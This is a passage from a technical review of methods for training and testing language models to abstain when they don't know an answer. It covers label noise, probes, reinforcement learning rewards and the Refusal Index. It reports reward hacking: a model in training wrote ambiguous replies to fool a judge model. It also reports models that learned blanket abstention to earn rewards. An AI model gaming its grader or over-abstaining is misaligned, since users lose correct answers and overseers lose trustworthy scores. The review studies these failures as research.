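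A developer with a different λ can still use the method by giving each "I don't know" example the weight λ. These examples then make up more than half of the total weight when λ(1 − *p*) exceeds *p*. This happens when *p* is below λ/(1 + λ), which is the correct threshold for that λ.

Xue and colleagues instead add estimates of the model's uncertainty to the prompt. They sample ten answers per question, compute the sampled accuracy and the entropy of the answers' meanings, and train two models to predict these numbers from the question alone. They then train the main model by reinforcement learning with both predictions in its prompt. Across three question sets, Llama 3 8B answered a known question correctly or refused an unknown one 43.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for similar reinforcement learning without the two numbers and 39.5% for R-Tuning. Removing the sampled accuracy lowered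 the result to 41.0%, while removing the entropy raised it slightly, so the sampled accuracy seems to account for the gain on these sets. The method still labels a question known even if only one of the ten answers is correct, and it needs the two extra models for every question users ask.

### Dropping the questions with mixed results

Another approach is to sample ten answers and keep only the questions with ten correct answers or none. Those with ten are labeled "known", as under the all-ten rule, and those with none are labeled "unknown", as under the one-in-ten rule. A question with *p* = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of being kept.

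When a developer's τ is 0.5, the filter removes nearly all sampling errors. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of false labels falls from 12% to less than 0.1%. When τ is 0.1, the filter doesn't reduce errors among the "unknown" labels, because the one-in-ten rule would give the same ones. With the same even spread, 31% of them are still false.

The filter also changes the number and mix of examples. It keeps 18% of the questions if *p* is spread evenly and about half if the spread is U-shaped. On the lopsided dataset modelled on *Inside-Out*, it keeps 79%, but 95% of those questions have "I don't know" as their target, compared with 75% under the one-in-ten rule. A developer would have to rebalance this set before training on it.

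An and colleagues tested the filter on TriviaQA with Qwen3 8B. They call a question known if the original model answered it correctly. Among known questions, let *C* be the number the trained model answers correctly, *E* the number it answers wrongly and *O* the number it abstains on. Among unknown questions, let *H* be the number it answers wrongly and *U* the number it abstains on. Their scores for answering and abstaining are

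$$F_{\text{ans}} = \frac{2C}{2C+2E+O+H} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{abs}} = \frac{2U}{2U+O+H}$$

and the reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The filter's gain of 1.2 points over labels from a single answer came entirely from abstention, where the score rose from 74.3 to 77.0, while the score for answering slipped from 75.8 to 75.5. On NQ, the filter raised reliability from 58.7 to 60.0.

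These gains are small and require ten times as many samples per question. The filter also fails to remove systematic errors. If the grader always rejects the model's correct answer to a question, the filter treats that question as one of the clearest cases of the model not knowing. The filter also discards most of the questions that the model answers correctly some of the time, which Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 made the best examples of answering.

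### Labels from the model's hidden states

An and colleagues' own method, GeoDe (short for "geometric denoising"), does most of its labelling without sampling. Its probe, a logistic regression, learns from one graded answer to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. From the hidden state **x** at a question's last token, it predicts a correct answer with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

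A question's signed distance from the flat boundary where *P* = 0.5 is

$$d = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

The sign of *d* determines the label for each of the other 77,600 or so training questions, and its size shows how clear the case is. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions with the largest distances, about 19,400, and fine-tunes on them with gold answers and "I don't know" as targets. A second version has the model answer every question and reads the hidden state at the end of the answer.

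The table gives reliability scores for training on TriviaQA. The rows marked "no selection" use the probe's labels without choosing questions by distance.

| Source of labels | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, NQ | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded answer | 75.0 | 58.7 | 74.4 | 58.7 |
| Ten answers, all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
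| Probe on question, no selection | 73.3 | 59.4 | 75.7 | 62.5 |
| Probe on question, farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 77.1 | 64.0 |
| Probe on answer, no selection | 74.1 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Probe on answer, farthest quarter | 75.6 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

On TriviaQA with Qwen, GeoDe's best version beats single-answer labels by 2.6 points and the all-or-nothing filter by 1.4. The filter scores higher than the GeoDe version that reads the answer (76.2 against 75.6) and ties with that version on NQ, although An and colleagues conclude that the filter is inferior to their method. GeoDe's gain is smaller for smaller models. On TriviaQA, it was 2.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.8 for one with 1.7 billion. On NQ, the smallest model did slightly worse with GeoDe than with single-answer labels.

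Distance does seem to matter. The rise in scores from the nearest to the farthest quarter, reported earlier for the probe on the question, also appears with the probe on the answer (70.5, 74.1 and 75.6). The amount kept matters too:

| Share of questions kept | Reliability on TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 |
| 50% | 75.6 |
| 75% | 75.4 |

Keeping a very small share of the questions leaves too few examples, and keeping a large share includes the doubtful ones again. These are test scores, so choosing 25% because it scores best would overstate how well the method works. At 50%, the lead over single-answer labels is only 0.6 points.

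Choosing questions by distance can also change the balance between answers and abstentions. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share labelled known. As that share rose, the trained model gave more correct and more wrong answers, especially on TriviaQA and SciQ. So part of the difference between near and far questions could come from a different share of "I don't know" targets.

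#### Can a probe be better than its own labels?

A probe can average out random errors in single-answer labels, even though it learns from one graded answer per question. Take 100 questions with similar hidden states, each with *p* = 0.8. Single answers would label about 20 of them unknown by chance. The probe fits one boundary to all 100 questions and, because most answers in that region are correct, labels them all known, which is right for any τ up to 0.8.

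Averaging does harm if the model always answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly and never the other 20. Labels based on single answers would then all be right, but the probe would wrongly change 20 of them to "known." Because GeoDe uses gold answers as targets, it would also train the model on 20 facts it doesn't know. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors either. If the grader rejects most correct dates, the probe learns to label questions about dates as unknown, including questions that nobody has graded.

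Averaging alone made little difference. Without selection by distance, the probe's labels did worse than single answers in both versions with Qwen on TriviaQA, while with Llama one version did better and the other worse. Selection accounts for the gain. It may work by favouring questions whose form suggests whether the model knows the answer, such as those about very famous or very obscure people. Training on the same selected questions with their graded answers as labels would show how much the probe's labels contribute.

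#### Filtering the claims in longer texts

The labels without distance selection adapt an idea from Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who used probes on longer texts in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They had three 7-billion-parameter models write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, and split the texts into single claims. One filter kept the claims that a checking model found supported by Wikipedia, and the other kept those that a probe on the writing model's hidden states predicted to be true. They then trained each model on its filtered texts, with the number of claims held equal, and on a refusal if no claim survived.

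The table shows the percentage of claims that were supported after training, for Mistral 7B.

| Filter | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Random claims kept | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Wikipedia check | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The probe did better than the Wikipedia check in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. This is surprising because the probe had learned from labels that the model used for the Wikipedia check gave to texts about other people and titles, and the texts the probe passed contained more unsupported claims. The checking model also scored the results, which if anything should have favoured the Wikipedia filter. Newman and colleagues argue that training on claims the model believes matters more than training on claims that are true.

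Vagueness may explain some of the gain, since the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. On biographies, the averages imply that the two filters led to about the same number of supported claims per request, but the probe led to about 30% fewer unsupported ones. Both filters made the texts much shorter, with Mistral going from 63 claims per biography before training to about 11 after.

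### Grading fresh answers during training

All these labels describe the model before fine-tuning, so they can become outdated as it trains. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by sampling a group of replies from the current model and scoring them, which requires no stored labels. If a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, then λ is 1, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the current *p* is above 0.5.

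The fixed scores can fail early in training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this with Llama 3.1 8B on NQ. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other replies contained no correct answers. In such a group abstaining always scores above average, so training makes it more likely. In some runs the model soon abstained on everything. All replies then had the same score, so the model learned nothing more.

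KARL sets the scores by a fresh label, much as REIN does. If at least one of eight replies is correct, it penalises abstentions as heavily as wrong answers, and otherwise it rewards them. Chance can still make this label wrong. A question with *p* = 0.2 fails eight times in a row 17% of the time, and four times in a row 41% of the time. The trained model's results reflect this:

| Replies per question | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
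|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2 | 56.8 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 |

Abstentions make the problem worse because they use up replies. If the model abstains half the time, a question with *p* = 0.2 has a 43% chance of getting no correct answer in eight replies. KARL would then reward abstaining, and the model would attempt an answer even less often. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues begin with a stage in which half the questions reward only correct answers. When all the questions in that stage did so, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so later training had no abstentions to reward.

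Some abstentions must therefore be present from the start. To supply them, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on medical exam questions before reinforcement learning, using either "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the questions or R-Tuning labels.

On NQ, Llama gave more correct answers when trained with KARL than with R-Tuning (42.7% against 24.8%) and slightly fewer wrong ones (16.7% against 18.4%), so KARL is clearly better whatever λ is. With Qwen2.5 7B, KARL gave 17 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 21 more wrong ones, so it is better only if λ is below about 0.8. The choice of training questions also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered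 51% wrongly.

#### Rewarding agreement between answers

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses agreement between the model's newly sampled answers as the signal. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a reward if at least five of the ten share its meaning, and one marked "unsure" earns a reward if fewer do. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

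The next table gives reliability scores for Llama 3 8B after training on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The two middle columns show methods that use the entropy of the answers' meanings, the first to make fixed labels and the second as a reward.

| Test | R-Tuning | Entropy, fixed labels | Entropy, reinforcement learning | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 79.0 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
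| TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| NQ | 43.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| SciQ | 39.5 | 31.0 | 57.0 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning does better than the reinforcement learning method on the questions it was trained on, but much worse on others. It may have learned which kinds of question are hard in ParaRel, its training set, since Seo and colleagues' small text encoder could predict Llama's errors there from the question alone. Much of the other method's advantage on new questions comes from reinforcement learning itself, since the entropy signal also transferred to them far better as a reward than as fixed labels.

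*TIAR* (2026) also uses the model's own replies during training to adjust the reward for abstaining. But it focuses on questions with no good answer, such as those with false premises, so its results provide little evidence about labeling what a model knows.

#### Errors that fresh grading keeps

Sampling more answers doesn't correct for a bad grader or a wrong gold answer, because every new sample repeats the error. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a grader's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues saw this when they used one judge model to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining. The model in training learned to write ambiguous replies, which the judge accepted as correct if they contained the gold answer and as uncertain if they didn't. They now detect abstentions with a fixed list of phrases before running the judge.

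The agreement reward doesn't depend on gold answers, but it rewards a model for saying "sure" when it has a stable false belief. An and Xu therefore add a reward for matching the gold answer, which makes training vulnerable to errors in the gold answers again. Without this added reward, the model learned to abstain on almost everything, because it could easily earn the agreement reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

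### What the same number of answers can buy

The published methods differ widely in how many answers they need. Two of the methods in the table come from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), which used a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Answers sampled for training |
|---|---|
| Multisample, 8,000 questions | 80,000 |
| All-or-nothing filter, for 19,400 examples | About 270,000 |
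| GeoDe, probe on the question | 10,000 |
| GeoDe, probe on the answer | About 87,600 |
| KARL, 19,200 questions | About 154,000 |
| Terven and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 12,096 per run |
| Terven and colleagues, answer selector | 8,000 |

The figure for the filter assumes a U-shaped dataset and a pipeline that stops sampling a question once it has one right and one wrong answer, which lowers the average from ten samples to seven. The studies used different models and tests, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods at equal compute. Still, GeoDe's question version matched or beat the filter on both test sets with a small fraction of the samples, so it is the better choice when developers can access hidden states.

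For training without a cutoff, it may be more efficient to sample each question only once. The variance formula for wordings also applies to a group of questions that look alike to the model. With *n* questions and *m* answers to each, the variance of the estimated average success rate is

$$\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}$$

where *B* is now the variance of *p* between questions and *W* the chance variation within one. If the hidden states reveal nothing about *p* and its spread is the U-shaped Beta(0.3, 0.3), *B* is 0.156 and *W* is 0.094. Ten answers to each of 8,000 questions then estimate the average only as precisely as one answer to each of about 12,000. The advantage of new questions shrinks as the hidden states reveal more about *p*, but extra answers to the same question never do better in this calculation. Single-answer labels are the least reliable for any one question, yet they may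 teach the model the most per sampled answer, provided the pipeline draws the answer at random.

Terven and colleagues' selector works in a similar way. They sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a separate component to predict whether each answer was correct, without labelling any question known or unknown. The system shows an answer only if its predicted chance of being correct exceeds a stated threshold. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's calibrated P(True), at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and its error rate on those answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. That is about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions, with almost the same number of wrong ones.

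The reinforcement learning runs varied the number of replies in each comparison, the thresholds in the prompts and the penalty for errors, but none of these changes produced a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs could turn out differently. Terven and colleagues tested the selector on NQ, reusing the training and calibration from TriviaQA. It beat the P(True) filter but scored below a system that never answers.

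## Testing abstention when the test labels are also uncertain

To check whether abstention training worked, researchers need to know which test questions the model could have answered, so they label the test set too, often more crudely than the training set. An and colleagues criticise training labels based on correctness because of lucky guesses and formatting failures, but they label their own test set using a single greedy answer to each question from the original model. Yang and colleagues also use one greedy answer to label each test question, although their training labels come from ten samples.

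Two labelling rules can conflict even if neither is wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right in two of ten samples but wrong under greedy decoding. Yang and colleagues' one-in-ten rule labels the question "known" for training, but their test treats the original model's answer as wrong. A model that had learned its training labels perfectly would try to answer, and if it got the question wrong again, its prudence score would fall. The trained model's prudence score was 47.7%, and part of the shortfall from 100% may therefore come from the difference between the two rules.

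### A perfect model with an imperfect score

Suppose a test has 500 questions that the model knows and 500 that it doesn't, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong.

| | Labelled known | Labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Truly known | 450 | 50 |
| Truly unknown | 50 | 450 |

The model answers every known question correctly and abstains on every unknown one, so its true rates of over-abstention and hallucination are both zero. However, it abstains on 50 of the 500 questions labelled known because those labels are wrong, so it appears to over-abstain 10% of the time. It also answers 50 mislabelled questions among the 500 labelled unknown, which looks like a hallucination rate of 10%.

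A tester can detect half of this problem by grading the new answers, since the 50 answers to "unknown" questions are all correct. Yang and colleagues' prudence score leaves out "unknown" questions that the model answers correctly, so the perfect model would still get 100%. But the tester can't grade an abstention, so the apparent over-abstention remains. The perfect model would get 94.7 on An and colleagues' reliability score if the tester left out the 50 correct answers, and 90 if the tester counted them as errors.

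The distortion also depends on how hard the test is. With 200 known and 800 unknown questions and the same 10% error rates, 260 questions get a "known" label, and 80 of those labels are false. The perfect model then appears to over-abstain on 31% of the questions labeled "known". So two models that are equally good at abstaining can get very different scores because one knows less.

Testers can estimate part of this error by comparing the original model with itself. If each test label comes from one random sample and *p* follows a Beta distribution, the share of questions answered correctly the first time but wrongly the second is

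$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

A fine-tuned model tested with random sampling could appear to lose 33% of its known questions on the flat dataset, and 19% on the U-shaped Beta(0.3, 0.3), even if the model hadn't changed. Greedy decoding hides this problem because rerunning the same prompt normally gives the same answer. A tester who uses greedy labels has to reword the questions to see how easily the labels change.

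In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) made this kind of comparison for small models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Some of its questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". Rath ran each original model with five random seeds at temperature 0.3 and counted how often an "unknown" in one run became a stereotyped answer in another. The share was below 1% for two models, 14.5% for a third and 27% for a fourth. After further training, the third model turned fewer of its abstentions into stereotyped answers than a rerun of the original did, so someone who saw only that loss would have mistaken noise for an effect of training. BBQ doesn't test factual recall, so these percentages don't apply to trivia, but the comparison would work the same way there.

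### When the training and test labels share an error

Random errors in the test labels make a good model look worse, but systematic errors can make a bad model look good. Suppose that, in the same set of 1,000 questions, the grader rejects every correct answer to 50 of the known ones, perhaps because it can't match the way the model writes dates. If the developer uses this grader for both sets of labels, training teaches the model to abstain on such questions, and the test counts those abstentions as correct. The model gets a perfect score even though it wrongly abstains on 10% of the questions it knows.

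A better model that answered all 500 known questions would do worse on this test. The grader would reject 50 of its answers, so it would appear to hallucinate on 50 of the 550 questions labelled unknown, or 9%. More samples or more test questions would not reveal the grader's errors. The tester needs a different grader, or people who check the answers against more than the gold answer.

Another safeguard is to use questions whose labels don't depend on the model's answers. Examples include Yang and colleagues' questions about papers from 2023 and Alcuna, a test with invented entities that An and colleagues used. Their version of Qwen3 8B abstained on 94.5% of Alcuna questions, compared with 78.2% for R-Tuning. Such tests cover only clear cases, though, and a model that always abstained would score 100%.

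Fixed labels can also be wrong. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, many of which contain questions with no good answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on it and also audited their benchmark data. Grading adds further errors. The grading model that *TIAR* uses on this benchmark agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time, so nearly one in five of its grades may be wrong.

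### The answers that an abstaining model withholds

Even with a perfect grader, an ordinary test can't show how many correct answers a model withheld. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, describe this as a dilemma. They treat honesty as a classification task in which the model should answer what it knows and decline the rest. Let *A* be the number of questions it answers, *K* the number it knows and *AK* the number in both groups. Then

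$$\text{precision} = \frac{AK}{A} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{AK}{K}$$

A tester can estimate precision by counting correct answers. Recall requires *K*, which includes questions that the model knew but declined.

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions, gets 400 right and abstains on the other 500. Its precision is 80%, but its recall depends on how many of the declined questions it could have answered, which these results don't show. Recall is 95% (400/420) if it could have answered 20 of them and 57% (400/700) if it could have answered 300.

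Labels from the model before training don't fully solve this problem, because training may have changed what the model can answer. Xu and colleagues also point out that models can answer different shares of the test questions, so each model has a different classification task and comparing their precision and recall isn't quite fair.

They propose a reliability score that needs no labels for the declined questions. (It is not the same as An and colleagues' score.) If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *r* the share declined, their formula simplifies to

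$$\text{reliability} = c + r(1-r)$$

The second term rewards abstaining on up to half the questions, regardless of which ones. A model that answers every question and gets 40% right scores 0.40. If it declines 30% of the questions at random, *c* falls to 0.28, but the model's score rises to 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49.

On arithmetic questions, their training raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 40.4 to 56.5. Declining 31% of the questions at random could have produced nearly half of that gain, raising the score to about 47.5. Precision rose from 37.8% to 72.8%, which is better evidence that the model had learned something, because random abstention leaves precision unchanged on average.

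### Asking again without the option to abstain

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes a Refusal Index from two passes. In the open pass, the model may answer or abstain. In the forced pass, the researchers find out what the model withheld by repeating the questions it declined with a prompt that requires an answer. The index is the rank correlation between the chance of abstaining on a question and the chance of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no such tendency.

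Suppose the model in the last example gets 100 of its 500 declined questions right in the forced pass. The missing number is then *K* = 400 + 100 = 500, and recall is 80%. (Lucky guesses in the forced pass would make *K* slightly too high.)

Going from these counts to a rank correlation requires a statistical model. Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to be wrong. The model abstains if its abstention score is above one threshold and is wrong if its error score is above another. With an abstention rate of *r* and an error rate of *μ* under forced answering, the thresholds are

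$$t_{\text{abstain}} = \Phi^{-1}(1-r) \qquad\qquad t_{\text{wrong}} = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The researchers find the ρ that makes the observed counts most probable and convert it into a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

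In the example, the model abstains on half the questions and would get half of them wrong. In this special case, the share of questions with both an abstention and an error is

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The observed share is 400 out of 1,000, which gives ρ = 0.81 and an index of 0.80. If 250 of the 500 errors had been among the declined questions and 250 among the answered ones, the share would be a quarter and the index would be 0.

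#### Results and stability

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 0.52 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.60) and GPT-4.1 had 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37). But GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly in the open pass, while Claude answered 9% correctly and abstained far more. Across all the models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The published estimate for Gemma 3 12B, 0.25, lies outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so one of those figures must be a mistake.

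They also checked whether the index stays the same when a prompt makes the model more cautious. The next table shows how much each measure varied across four prompts, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean and then averaged over five models. The other columns show how well eight test settings agreed on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would give about 0.25.

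| Measure | Variation across prompts | Agreement on rankings | Agreement after removing effects of accuracy and abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Abstention rate | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Correct answers, attempted questions | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The index varies least across prompts, so it seems to measure something other than caution. But its rankings of models agree only moderately from one test to another. It compares well with the other measures only after the researchers remove what accuracy and abstention rates explain. It also needs about 25% more questions than measures based on attempted answers to reach the same stability.

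#### What one answer per pass can show

The index is defined in terms of the model's chance of abstaining and its chance of being wrong on each question. Two passes measure how often abstentions and errors fall on the same questions, but not these per-question chances.

Suppose the chance of abstaining on each question equals the chance of getting it wrong, so the true rank correlation is 1. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an abstention and an error coincide on a third of the questions, and the two-pass estimate is only 0.48. If the chances instead follow a U-shaped Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, the estimate is 0.82. The estimate therefore depends on how close the chances are to 0 or 1, as well as on how well the model orders the questions. A model that orders questions perfectly could get the same moderate scores that Pan and colleagues interpret as a large gap from perfect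 abstention.

The data can't test the assumption of normal scores very well either. Once the abstention and error rates are fixed, the four counts contain only one more piece of information, which ρ can match exactly. Pan and colleagues report that the normal model fits better on average than three alternatives. One of these, the Student-*t* model, includes the normal model as a limiting case, so its best fit can't be worse than the normal model's. Its poorer reported fit suggests the fitting procedure did not always find the best parameter values.

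Repeating the open pass is a more direct check. For SimpleQA, Pan and colleagues sampled 100 replies per question to estimate the chance of abstaining, then measured how well that estimate separated correct answers from wrong ones. The resulting AUROC had a correlation of 85% with the index. This supports using the index to compare models with little compute, but not to judge how close any of them is to perfect.

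Both passes rely on a grader, so a model that had learned the grader's mistakes would score higher on the index. The model must also follow both prompts, but one trained to say "I don't know" may keep saying it when told to answer. Even if the model complies, the forced answer may differ from the one it withheld.

Moon ran into these difficulties when asking models to answer all 1,000 test questions with no option to abstain, to check whether they had declined the right ones. For every 100 questions the models had declined, about 7 more had correct forced answers than if the models had declined the same number of questions by choosing those whose answers had the lowest P(True). This result was sensitive to how Moon handled questions whose answers changed between the prompts with and without the option to abstain. A similar comparison with P(IK) gave a different result when a rule-based grader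 replaced the grading model.

### What a study should report

Readers can't judge an over-abstention rate unless they know how the researchers made the test labels. Researchers should state the trial count *m*, cutoff τ, temperature and prompt for their test labels as well as their training labels. If they used different rules for the two sets, they should also report the score a model would get on the test if it had learned the training labels perfectly.

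A single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate the grader, because sensitivity and specificity affect the labels in opposite ways, and a grader can be good at judging answers but bad at recognising abstentions. Human checkers should look at a random sample of replies, plus some on which two graders disagree. Moon did both and found that the grading model agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies, compared with 83.8% for the rule-based grader. On 60 replies where the two graders disagreed, the figures were 86.7% and 10.0%.

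Researchers should also generate the test labels a second time and report how many change. If the labels come from greedy answers, the second set requires rewording the prompt. The same comparison shows how much apparent over-abstention would occur without any training, and researchers should report that amount next to the trained model's figure.

Results by band of *p* would be the most useful addition. A researcher could sample the original model 100 times on each of 500 test questions, sort the questions into bands, and report the trained model's shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each. This takes 50,000 answers, fewer than Yang and colleagues drew to train Multisample. A single over-abstention rate counts an abstention at *p* = 0.95 the same as one at *p* = 0.55, although the first loses nine times as much expected score when λ = 1. Bands would also let readers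 with a different λ apply their own cutoff. Forcing the trained model to answer would then show whether it can still answer the known questions it declines.

Some papers from 2026 meet parts of this standard. Moon reports the most about grading, and Rath reports what happens when the original model answers again. Li and colleagues audited the benchmark data they used. Huang and colleagues tested REIN with labels from 64 new attempts per question, by far the largest *m* for test labels in these studies. An and colleagues average their results over three random seeds, which reduces training noise but doesn't correct any errors in the test labels. None of these papers breaks down its main results by *p*. Moon, An and colleagues, and Li and colleagues could not have done so from their abstention tests, because they took only one greedy answer per question and prompt.
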